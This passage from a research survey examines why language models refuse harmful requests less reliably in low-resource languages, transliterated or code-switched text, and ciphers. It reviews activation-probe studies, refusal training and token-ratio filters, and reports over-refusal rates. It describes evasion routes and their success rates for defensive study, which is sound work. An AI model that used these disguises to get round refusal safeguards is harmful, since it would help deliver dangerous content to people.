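Yong, Deng, Marx and their colleagues all separated harmful replies from irrelevant or incoherent ones. A refusal rate alone doesn't do this, because a model that replies with nonsense has neither refused nor helped. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) makes the same point about its own tests in Spanish and Chinese, and calls for researchers to examine unsafe compliance separately. The fall to between 35% and 55% in *LSR* could therefore include many useless replies. That might help reconcile it with Marx and Dunaiski's results for single prompts, in which language had a clear effect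 on the mix of harmful, harmless and unrelated replies but no statistically significant effect on harm. Even there, every model had its lowest harmful rate in English, which suggests that language made some difference.

Grading refusals is harder in these languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares harmful prompts in ten African languages with their English translations. A standard evaluator measured low refusal rates in most of the African languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the exceptions. The project's own evaluator measured higher rates, possibly because it did not cut off longer replies.

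*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) measured comprehension and refusal separately for GPT-4. Its following rate is the share of replies that are relevant to the request, and its harmful rate is the share of relevant replies that give harmful content. These correspond roughly to *r* and 1 − *q* in the earlier formula. In nine high-resource languages, GPT-4 followed nearly 100% of the requests and gave harmful answers to about 1% of those. In nine low-resource languages, it followed 74% and gave harmful answers to 30% of those.

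Multiplying the two low-resource figures gives a harmful-answer rate of about 22% across all requests. If GPT-4 had refused as reliably as it did in French or German, the rate would have been under 1%, however many requests it understood. The increase therefore came from weaker refusal, while poorer comprehension lowered the rate from a possible 30% to 22%.

An answer can be relevant but incorrect. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* also scores the correctness of models' answers from 1 to 5. Llama 8B averages 2.7 in low-resource languages, down from 4.5 in English, while Llama 70B drops only from 4.8 to 4.0. Harmful instructions from a small model may therefore be too unreliable to use in these languages, but those from a larger model are likely to be more reliable.

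Models rarely refuse harmless requests just because of the language. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of ordinary medical questions, GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, gave blanket refusals to text written in homoglyphs.

### How far refusal training reaches

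English is usually the safest language for single requests, even though models understand it best, so understanding a request is not enough to make a model answer it. A language is dangerous when a model understands it well enough to help but refuses less reliably in it. This fits Wei and colleagues' version of the exposure hypothesis, mismatched generalization, but not the stronger idea that comprehension itself makes a model less safe.

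Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the open model Llama 2 7B. Before any safety training, the rate of harmful answers was 77% in high-resource languages and 80% in low-resource ones. In the version that Meta trained as a chatbot, the rates were 36% and 57%. Training reduced harmful answers in both groups, but much less in low-resource languages, so the gap grew from 3 percentage points to 21.

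The size of that gap is uncertain. Deng and colleagues tested the same chatbot and found unsafe replies to only about 2% of prompts in each group of languages, along with many invalid replies in the low-resource group. The prompts, languages and graders all differed, but that doesn't obviously explain rates so far apart.

Translating the refusal training helped less in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones when Shen and colleagues tried it with Llama 2. After training on examples in both kinds of language, the model's harmful rate fell by 20 points in high-resource languages and 10 in low-resource ones. A second method, based on human preferences, lowered it by only 11 and 2 points, respectively. They attribute the smaller drops in low-resource languages to the small amount of text in those languages in the model's original training. A model that handles Hausa poorly may learn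 little from Hausa examples of refusal, especially machine-translated ones.

Deng and colleagues had more success with ChatGPT, which gave far fewer invalid replies than the small open models they tested. They fine-tuned it on 500 examples in ten languages, some showing refusals and the rest showing ordinary help. Its average rate of unsafe answers in the nine non-English languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. Its accuracy on two tests of general ability also fell, from about 47% to 41% with that mix of examples and to 35% when every example was a refusal.

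SeaLLM-v2, which its developers trained for Southeast Asian languages, did much better in Thai than in Swahili, which was not one of its target languages. In Thai, 2% of its replies were invalid and 4% were unsafe. In Swahili, 64% were invalid and 30% were unsafe, so about 85% of its intelligible replies were harmful. A model can evidently learn both to read Thai and to refuse harmful requests in it, but SeaLLM-v2's training covered both at once, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

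The same problem affects commercial models, whose developers rarely publish how much text or refusal training they used in each language. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* argues that separating the two explanations requires that information and experiments that vary one kind of training at a time. But a failure to recognize harm can't be the whole explanation. The typical generalist judge in BELLS-O flagged 80% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also reports that models often answer such requests even though their internal activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

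## Measurements inside the model: recognizing harm and refusing it

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized it and answered anyway. The second case is more promising for the defense hypothesis, because the model would already have the information it needs to refuse. The reply doesn't show which case occurred, so researchers try to tell them apart by examining the numbers the model computes while it reads the prompt.

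### The harmfulness direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activation, which reflects what the model has computed so far about that token and the text before it. Each activation is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. If activations from harmful prompts tend to fall in one region and those from harmless prompts in another, the line from the harmless region to the harmful one gives a harmfulness direction.

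To find it, researchers pick a layer and a token position, run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and average the activations of each set. If the averages are μ_H and μ_N, the direction is

*v* = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

where the bars stand for length, so *v* always has length 1. The harmfulness score of a new prompt *x* with activation *h*(*x*) is

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*,

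which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that two harmful prompts are at (3, 4) and (5, 6), and two harmless ones are at (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful prompt at (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0, and the other scores 7.8. The harmless prompts score 0.8 and 2.0. A cutoff of 3.9, halfway between the two groups' average scores, separates the groups.

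This kind of score is a simple activation probe. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a direction while the model runs to see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found different signals for harmfulness and refusal. Earlier research had found a direction that controls refusal, and many assumed that it also represented harm. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's text to show where the model's reply should begin. The paper compared activations at the last of these tokens with those at the last token of the user's instruction.

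Zhao and colleagues looked closely at the model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful prompts that the model accepted were close to those for harmful prompts that it refused. At the end of the formatting, they were close to those for harmless prompts that it accepted. The activation at the end of the instruction therefore mostly reflects what the user is asking for, and the one at the end of the formatting reflects what the model is about to do. The directions at the two positions were almost unrelated. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

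The researchers then asked models whether an instruction could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No." When the instruction was to make a cake, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly." Strengthening the refusal direction left it at "No." The researchers took this as a sign that the model's judgment hadn't changed, but "No" is also a natural way to refuse, which weakens this evidence. When the instruction was dangerous, strengthening the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly," to "No," though the model presumably still judged the instruction harmful. The refusal direction seems to push the model toward words of refusal regardless of the question. The harmfulness result doesn't have this problem because the model switched to "Certainly," which isn't a refusal.

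Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its harmfulness signal. According to an online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a detector based on this signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Other jailbreaks may affect both signals. *HARC* (2026), which proposes training that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its reply.

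### Harm that models detect in Khmer but don't refuse

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) applied these methods to translated requests. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. They classed ten languages as high-resource because each makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and six as low-resource because each makes up less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, they also refused about 10% of harmless prompts.

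The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from only the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all the others. They evaluated the scores using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all of them. A direction learned from languages such as English and Chinese therefore still separates most harmful prompts from harmless ones in languages such as Khmer, where the models refuse fewer than half of the harmful prompts on average.

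A high AUC doesn't mean that the same cutoff works in every language. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts tend to score lower in low-resource languages. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that translating the prompts into Khmer lowers the second number in every activation by 4. Each score then falls by 3.2:

| Prompt | Activation in English | Score in English | Activation in Khmer | Score in Khmer |
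|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| Harmful 2 | (5, 6) | 7.8 | (5, 2) | 4.6 |
| Harmless 1 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (0, −3) | −2.4 |
| Harmless 2 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (2, −3) | −1.2 |

Both harmful prompts still score higher than both harmless ones, so the AUC is still 1. But a model that refuses only prompts scoring above 3.9 now refuses just one of the two harmful prompts. A cutoff of 0.3 would separate the groups again. Real scores overlap more, but the experiments fit the same explanation. Strengthening the harmfulness direction restored many of the missing refusals, and it had to be strengthened more for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones.

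### Recalibrating with 32 examples

If the cutoff is the problem, a few examples in each language should be enough to correct it. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Without retraining the model, their method strengthens the harmfulness direction when the classifier flags a prompt and suppresses that direction otherwise.

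They judged the method by its selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. Averaged over the three models and six low-resource languages, the method refused 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones, for a selectivity of 54.5. The unmodified models averaged 34.0. Two earlier methods that also adjust activations, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. AdaSteer scored so low because it refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Both are weak baselines because neither improved on the unmodified models, so the improvement that matters is from 34.0 to 54.5.

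The models also differed in what they needed:

| Model | Selectivity before | With high-resource data only | With 32 examples per class added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Most of the gain for Qwen and Gemma came before the method used any examples in the target language. Llama got worse at first and improved only with those examples, so a cutoff set on high-resource languages isn't safe to reuse without checking it in the target language.

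Harmful prompts often went unrefused even when the classifier had flagged them. Of the harmful prompts that Qwen didn't refuse, the classifier had flagged 68%. The worst case was Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts, but 52% of all the harmful prompts were flagged and not refused.

The automatic judge counted garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so the replies to those prompts weren't necessarily harmful. Before the intervention, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals were unrelated to whether a prompt was harmful. It may have understood too little Amharic to help much.

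The paper's title is also stronger than its conclusion, which is that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. If a harmful prompt's score is too low to trigger a refusal, that could count as either a failure to act or a weak representation of harm. The label matters less than fixing the problem, and a low score is easier to fix than a missing one.

### Four ways to change a request across 18 languages

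Aziz and colleagues studied only ordinary translation. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, added three other changes. They started with 385 harmful English prompts and gave each one a harmless twin with the same structure and length. They then applied the four changes to both versions in 18 languages, which made 55,440 prompts. Here is a harmless sentence in Russian for each change:

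| Change | "Water the tomatoes tonight" |
|---|---|
| Translation | Полей помидоры сегодня вечером |
| Code-switching (translating only the key words) | Water the помидоры tonight |
| Transliteration (writing the translation in another alphabet) | Polei pomidory segodnya vecherom |
| Translationese (translating into Russian, back into English and into Russian again) | Полейте помидоры сегодня вечером |

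The prompts were sent to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for many languages. Under ordinary translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful prompts in the five highest-resource languages, but 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. The extra round of translation made this failure rate much higher in some languages. Aya's rate in Korean rose from 14% to 51%, perhaps because the repeated translation softened the wording.

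Code-switching, or mixing languages within a prompt, worked fairly evenly across languages as a way to avoid refusal. Llama failed to refuse 82% of prompts with key words in Yoruba and 46% of those with key words in Guarani. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language, but they didn't test this directly.

Transliteration had the most extreme results. Llama failed to refuse 99% of the harmful prompts when they were written in Korean or Hindi using Latin letters, and 97% when they were in romanized Chinese. These languages have plenty of training text, but most of it is in their usual scripts, so the amount of text in a language is a poor guide to how safely a model handles it in an unusual script. Romanized Chinese without tone marks is also ambiguous, since many characters share a spelling such as "shi."

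Some of the other transliteration results are hard to believe. Qwen's rate for Scottish Gaelic fell from 90% under ordinary translation to about zero. Ifebi and colleagues say they converted every language outside the Romance family to Latin letters, but Gaelic already uses them, so the prompts should hardly have changed. They also report that Qwen's rate was zero for transliterated Yoruba, 38 points below English, and that its rate for Russian was 48 points below English. These figures imply an English rate of 38% and an impossible Russian rate of −10%. The near-total failures in Korean, Hindi and Chinese are probably real because they are so large and recur across models, but the figures for languages that already use Latin letters need checking.

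Some replies that weren't refusals may also have been useless, because the filter for incoherent replies checked only language, characters and length.

### A weak signal and a lost one

Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language and layer. They distinguish two ways a harmful prompt can fail to trigger a refusal. In subthreshold activation, the model represents the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. In semantic recovery failure, the model loses the harmful meaning before that meaning can trigger one.

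Swahili is the best example of a weak signal. Probes still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an AUC of at least about 0.85, yet Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful prompts and Aya 95%. This pattern resembles the lowered scores that Aziz and colleagues found. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in the late layers, which suggests that the signal was lost.

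The researchers also attribute the failures on romanized text to a lost signal. This is plausible, but their charted probe results cover only ordinary translation, so the explanation rests mostly on the models' replies. They describe their evidence as correlational and leave direct tests of cause to later work.

A developer can compensate for a weak signal by lowering the cutoff, as Aziz and colleagues did, but no cutoff will help if the signal is gone. In that case, the model has to learn to read the text better. A model that doesn't understand a request may also be unable to give useful help with it, so the 99% failure rate on romanized Korean could be less dangerous than it sounds.

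### Does poor separation explain the failures?

Aziz and colleagues used prompts that extend a dataset from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages are nearly parallel, so changing the English direction also changes refusals in other languages. They attributed jailbreaks by translation to poor separation between the activations of harmful and harmless prompts in languages other than English.

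They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean tighter, better-separated groups. English had the highest score in all three models they charted, as their explanation predicts. But Yoruba and German don't fit it:

| Model | German: separation | German: harmful prompts not refused | Yoruba: separation | Yoruba: harmful prompts not refused |
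|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.317 | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 | 13.5% | 0.288 | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.288 | 1.4% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

In Llama and Qwen, the two groups have a higher separation score in Yoruba than in German, though the models refuse far less often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues argue that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the groups are poorly separated. If they are right, the score isn't a good measure of the separation that their explanation depends on. They also note that they measured the layer where refusal takes shape, after the model has recognized harm. Poor separation there could result from not refusing rather than cause it.

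*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found a pattern closer to the one Wang and colleagues expected. Qwen2.5 14B failed to refuse 5% of harmful prompts in English (separation score 0.356), 25% in Belarusian (0.169), 62% in Yoruba (0.085), 88% in Bashkir (0.046) and 92% in Tajik (0.065). The study covers only one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations through related languages without being a native speaker.

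The study also shows how much the choice of layer can matter. At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. But the Bashkir signal lined up best with English several layers later, and the Tajik signal several layers earlier. A researcher who looked at a single layer could conclude that the signal was missing when it was in a different layer.

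### Why two studies disagree about Yoruba

Aziz and colleagues found a usable harmfulness signal in Yoruba, and Ifebi and colleagues found almost none in late layers. They both tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of models probably isn't the main reason. Their methods differ in other ways:

| | Aziz and colleagues | Ifebi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | One middle layer in each model | All layers |
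| Token | Last token of the whole prompt | Last token of the whole prompt |
| What they used to score prompts | One direction from ten high-resource languages | A separate probe for each language |
| Harmless prompts | Ordinary instructions from another dataset | Rewritten copies of the harmful prompts |

Measuring at different layers could explain much of the disagreement. A signal can be strong in the middle layers and fade in later ones, where the model is mainly preparing the first word of its reply. If the model is about to answer harmful and harmless prompts alike, its activations in those later layers may no longer need to differ.

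The token position was the same, but it wasn't the best place to test whether the models recognized harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the last token of the whole prompt reflects what the model is about to do, while harm is clearest at the end of the user's instruction. A probe might therefore fail at the last token only because the model isn't about to refuse. The *Minionese* result is thus weaker evidence that the models failed to recognize harm in Yoruba. Repeating the test at the end of the instruction would be a simple check.

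The choice of harmless prompts probably matters too. Aziz and colleagues compared requests for crimes and abuse with everyday instructions, which differ in topic and style as well as in harm. Ifebi and colleagues changed only the harmful phrase, so their probes had far fewer differences to detect. If machine translation garbled that phrase in Yoruba, the two versions might have become almost identical.

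Studies also disagree about how similar the directions are across languages. In *Minionese*, the harmfulness directions for the lowest-resource languages are nearly perpendicular to the English ones, and even those for high-resource languages are 40 to 65 degrees away, whereas Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel directions. Some of this difference probably comes from how the two teams computed the directions. With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred prompts, many different directions can separate the same two groups of prompts, and separately trained probes may find different ones. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's tends to give more stable results. The large angles therefore don't rule out a signal shared across languages, and the success of Aziz and colleagues' direction in new languages is good evidence for one.

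### What a probe can't prove

A probe finds whatever best separates its two sets of prompts, which may not be harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from everyday instructions, and the probes were about 99% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. They then replaced the harmful parts with harmless ones but kept the sentence structure, so a request about a weapon might become one about bread. Probes trained on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, flagged roughly three-quarters of these harmless look-alikes. When the researchers rephrased the look-alikes to remove the familiar sentence patterns, most of the false alarms disappeared.

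A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original datasets, with most results above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, were also 94 to 98% accurate. High accuracy on such datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model has understood anything.

This criticism applies directly to the translation studies, because Wang, Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, and Aziz and colleagues all drew harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that *False Sense of Security* also used. Memorized English words can't explain why a direction works in Khmer, which has a different vocabulary and script. But a request for a recipe is still about food after translation, so the direction could be tracking topic or the type of request. Aziz and colleagues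 also tested their classifiers on harmful prompts from two other datasets, and Gemma's had a balanced accuracy of over 90%. But the harmless prompts still came from the original source, so the test didn't remove this problem.

*False Sense of Security* argues that the models themselves understand harm, because they classified 96.5 to 100% of prompts correctly when asked directly. But the reported results cover the original datasets, not the harmless look-alikes. Counting words also works well on the original datasets, so these results don't show that the models would have avoided the probes' mistakes.

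Changing a direction and watching the model's behavior gives better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the direction has some effect, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction makes a model refuse but doesn't represent harm, so an increase in refusals can't prove that a direction represents harm.

A failed probe is equally inconclusive, because the information may be in another layer, at another token, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A stronger test of whether the model recognizes harm in Yoruba would use matched harmful and harmless prompts translated by native speakers, measure activations at the end of the instruction, and check separately that the model understood each prompt.

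### Ciphers

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of measurement for other disguises in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect harmful conversations about subjects such as biological weapons, then tested it on text in five ciphers, including the ASCII code used in CipherChat and one that swaps neighboring letters.

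The ordinary model couldn't read the ciphers, and the probe's AUC was only about 0.60. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to understand them, the same probe, without retraining, reached an AUC of up to 0.989, close to its 0.999 on plain text. The disguised text itself was no easier to read, so the improvement must have come from the change in the model.

This is the clearest evidence that when a model learns to read a disguise, it can also gain an internal signal for harm in the disguised text. It supports an important part of the defense hypothesis, since the probe worked without anyone teaching the model about harm separately in each cipher. But the experiment doesn't show that the model would refuse. The fine-tuning imitated an attack that developers worry about, in which someone teaches a model a secret code to get around its refusal training. The probe also read whole conversations,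 so some of the signal may have come from harmful replies instead of the user's request.

He and colleagues didn't test leetspeak, spaced letters or diacritics. Models can often read these without special training, so their activations may already carry a signal for harm. But a model might read "70m47035" correctly and still give the request a lower harmfulness score than the same request in plain English, as happened with Khmer. Researchers could test whether leetspeak weakens the signal by comparing scores for the same harmful and harmless requests in both forms. They could also check the models' replies to see whether a weaker signal leads to fewer refusals.

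## Experiments that train models or filters on disguised text

When He et al. taught a model to read a cipher, it also developed an internal signal for harm in the enciphered text, but nobody had trained it to refuse based on that signal. Developers can try to train the model to do this, or they can train the external filter to handle disguised text. Either kind of training may work on the disguises it includes but fail on new ones, so the most informative tests use disguises left out of training.

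### Reasoning about written rules

Most refusal training gives a model examples of requests and good replies, and the model has to infer the rules from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a more direct method, which the company used for o1 and its other o-series models. These models write out a chain of thought before they reply, and the method trains them to consult OpenAI's safety rules as they do so. It has four steps:

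1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and it writes its reasoning and a reply. A second model, which can also see the rules, picks out the good examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the rest. Since the reasoning still refers to the rules, the model has to learn them.
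4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a model that can see the rules scores new replies, and the trained model learns to reason in ways that earn high scores.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asked in ROT13 for a payment method that the police couldn't trace, and told o1 to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request letter by letter, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, compared the request with the rules and refused. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in ROT13 in 2023, whereas o1 could read the request and still refused, as the defense hypothesis predicts.

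There is good reason to expect the same with other codes, because once the model has written the decoded request in its chain of thought, the request is in plain English, which refusal training covers best. A model that decodes the text before deciding what to do therefore doesn't need separate practice at refusing in every code, but it does need to have learned to refuse at that point. DeepSeek-R1 can also reason at length, but it refused fewer than half of the requests for malicious software that researchers sent with the CipherChat method.

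OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and o1 was better at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that sound harmful. OpenAI also says that the method generalizes well to situations outside the training data. But in its announcement OpenAI gives no separate figures for encoded or multilingual prompts and doesn't say whether the training included ROT13. If it did, the ROT13 example shows only that o1 learned to refuse requests in a code used in its training.

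The test also used old jailbreaks. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that they were designed for models without this training, and he expects new ones to appear that target the chain of thought. Later results with ciphers partly support this. In *MetaCipher*, even the most resistant model complied with some enciphered requests.

Other research supports the idea behind the method. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports that a model trained directly on refusals learns to rely on superficial shortcuts. Training it to reason about each request from safety guidelines made it considerably better at resisting attacks unlike those in its training data. If a shortcut depends on a particular English phrase, Base64 would hide that phrase, but reasoning about the decoded request could still work. Some unsafe behavior remains in models trained this way, which *Deliberative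 Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes to the base models they started from.

Training a model only on a reasoning model's replies can make it easier to jailbreak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned three small open models on safe refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. This raised the jailbreak success rate on the MultiJail prompts for all three, by up to 16.6 percentage points. The small models may have learned the wording of the refusals without the judgment behind them, but this result alone doesn't show that.

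OpenAI has since changed its training to focus on whether the model's reply is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that training a model either to comply fully or to refuse makes it brittle when the user's intent is obscured. Obscured intent is different from obscured text. A request in ROT13 may be explicit once decoded, while a biology question in plain English may have an innocent or a malicious purpose. Focusing on the reply could still help with disguised requests, because a harmful reply has to contain the dangerous information whatever form the request took.

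### Refusal training in 44 languages

Training a model to refuse in many languages is difficult because well-behaved models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid this problem by replacing the harmful words with placeholders before translation. A question about growing an illegal plant becomes "How do I grow PLANT indoors?", which a model will translate. They then fill in the placeholder in the new language. Filling it with "tomatoes" produces a harmless version of the original question, so the data also teaches the model what not to refuse.

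The researchers turned 2,000 harmful English prompts into training data in 44 languages. They fine-tuned several small open models on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, then trained them with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer the better of its own replies. They tested the trained models on versions of 200 other harmful prompts in up to 60 languages, along with harmless counterparts. The math column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

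| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Harmless twins refused, before → after | Math accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Both Apertus models improved on harmful and harmless requests alike. Olmo didn't clearly become more discerning, because it answered 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests but refused 17 points more of the harmless ones. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since native or fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Llama did well on the twins, but on OR-Bench, another test of unnecessary refusals, its rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. (By the researchers'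 own check, about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts deserve a refusal.)

All four models got worse at math, by 7 to 16 points. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* also trained models on refusals in several languages and found no loss of general performance, but it measured that with Global MMLU, a test of knowledge. Apertus 8B's score on the similar MMLU test didn't drop either, though its math accuracy fell by 12 points. A developer who tests only knowledge could therefore miss a loss of math ability. Aziz and colleagues' recalibration of the harmfulness signal avoids retraining the model, but it needs examples in each language.

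Refusals also improved in languages missing from the training data, by nearly as much as in the 44 it included. The test prompts came from the same translation process as the training prompts, which may have helped. But a model that had only memorized how to refuse in 44 languages wouldn't have improved so much in the others. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* found that training in English alone isn't enough for other languages, even when the categories of harm are the same. Varied training data may therefore be what lets a model refuse harmful requests in text it can read but wasn't trained to refuse.

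If that is right, training a model to refuse harmful requests in several ciphers might also teach it to refuse them in a cipher it wasn't trained on. Neuwinger and colleagues trained only on languages, so their experiment doesn't show whether this would work. The studies of harmfulness directions found that languages share a lot of structure inside a model, but a model may not connect an unusual cipher to plain English in the same way.

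Their tests of larger, untrained models also suggest that English isn't always the safest language. Olmo 3.1 32B answered none of the 200 harmful prompts in English and 13.7% of the translated versions, but Llama 3.3 70B answered 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. The researchers didn't separate refusals from confused replies, so some of Llama's apparent safety in other languages could be due to poor comprehension.

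### Counting characters per token

A filter can detect many disguises without interpreting them, because disguised text breaks into more tokens than plain English of the same length. Zychlinski and Kainan divide the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flag the prompt if the result is below a cutoff. The best cutoffs they found for four common tokenizers ranged from 2.69 to 2.92, with GPT-4o's tokenizer having the highest.

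"Water the tomatoes tonight" has 26 characters, including spaces. If each word is one token, as common words usually are, the ratio is

26 / 4 = 6.5.

The leetspeak version, "W473r 7h3 70m47035 70n16h7", also has 26 characters. A tokenizer that cuts digits into groups of up to three, such as GPT-4's, splits it into 18 tokens, three of them single spaces. The ratio falls to

26 / 18 ≈ 1.4,

well below the cutoff. Spacing out the letters gives 45 characters in about 23 tokens, a ratio of about 2.0, so this filter should flag that too, though Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test it. The passage they put into a Caesar cipher went from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

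The check takes almost no extra computation, because the system has to split the prompt into tokens anyway, and it requires no training on codes. Zychlinski and Kainan chose the cutoffs using five disguises (binary, Base64, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak), but the same measurement should detect any other disguise that breaks up common words. It won't detect a code made of ordinary words. If a user and a model agree that "umbrellas" means tomatoes, "Water the umbrellas tonight" still has a normal ratio.

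The 99% accuracy comes from about 20,000 English prompts and their disguised versions, but harmless text that isn't English prose can also look disguised. The London phone number 020 7946 0018 has 13 characters and takes seven tokens under the same splitting rule, or 1.9 characters per token. One number in a long message won't lower the average much. But Zychlinski and Kainan also propose checking a few tokens at a time, to stop attackers from hiding an encoded phrase in normal text. That version would probably flag the phone number, as well as serial numbers, passwords and some computer code.

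Chinese and Arabic also have low ratios. To recognize them, Zychlinski and Kainan add the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model trained mostly on English. This tokenizer splits 你好吗 ("How are you?") into six tokens, and each token decodes to at least one character on its own. The decoded tokens therefore total at least six characters, while the original text has only three. For English or leetspeak the two counts are equal, so a mismatch means that the text is in another script and that the usual cutoff doesn't apply.

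This spares Chinese speakers from constant false alarms, but it also leaves disguised Chinese unchecked. Zychlinski and Kainan set that problem aside because they had no firm evidence that such attacks work. *SinoGlyphBench* has since shown that disguised Chinese characters make models miss harmful text. The fix also doesn't help with languages such as Swahili. Swahili uses the same letters as English, but a tokenizer with fewer Swahili words in its vocabulary is likely to cut them into shorter pieces.

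### A small filter trained on eight disguises

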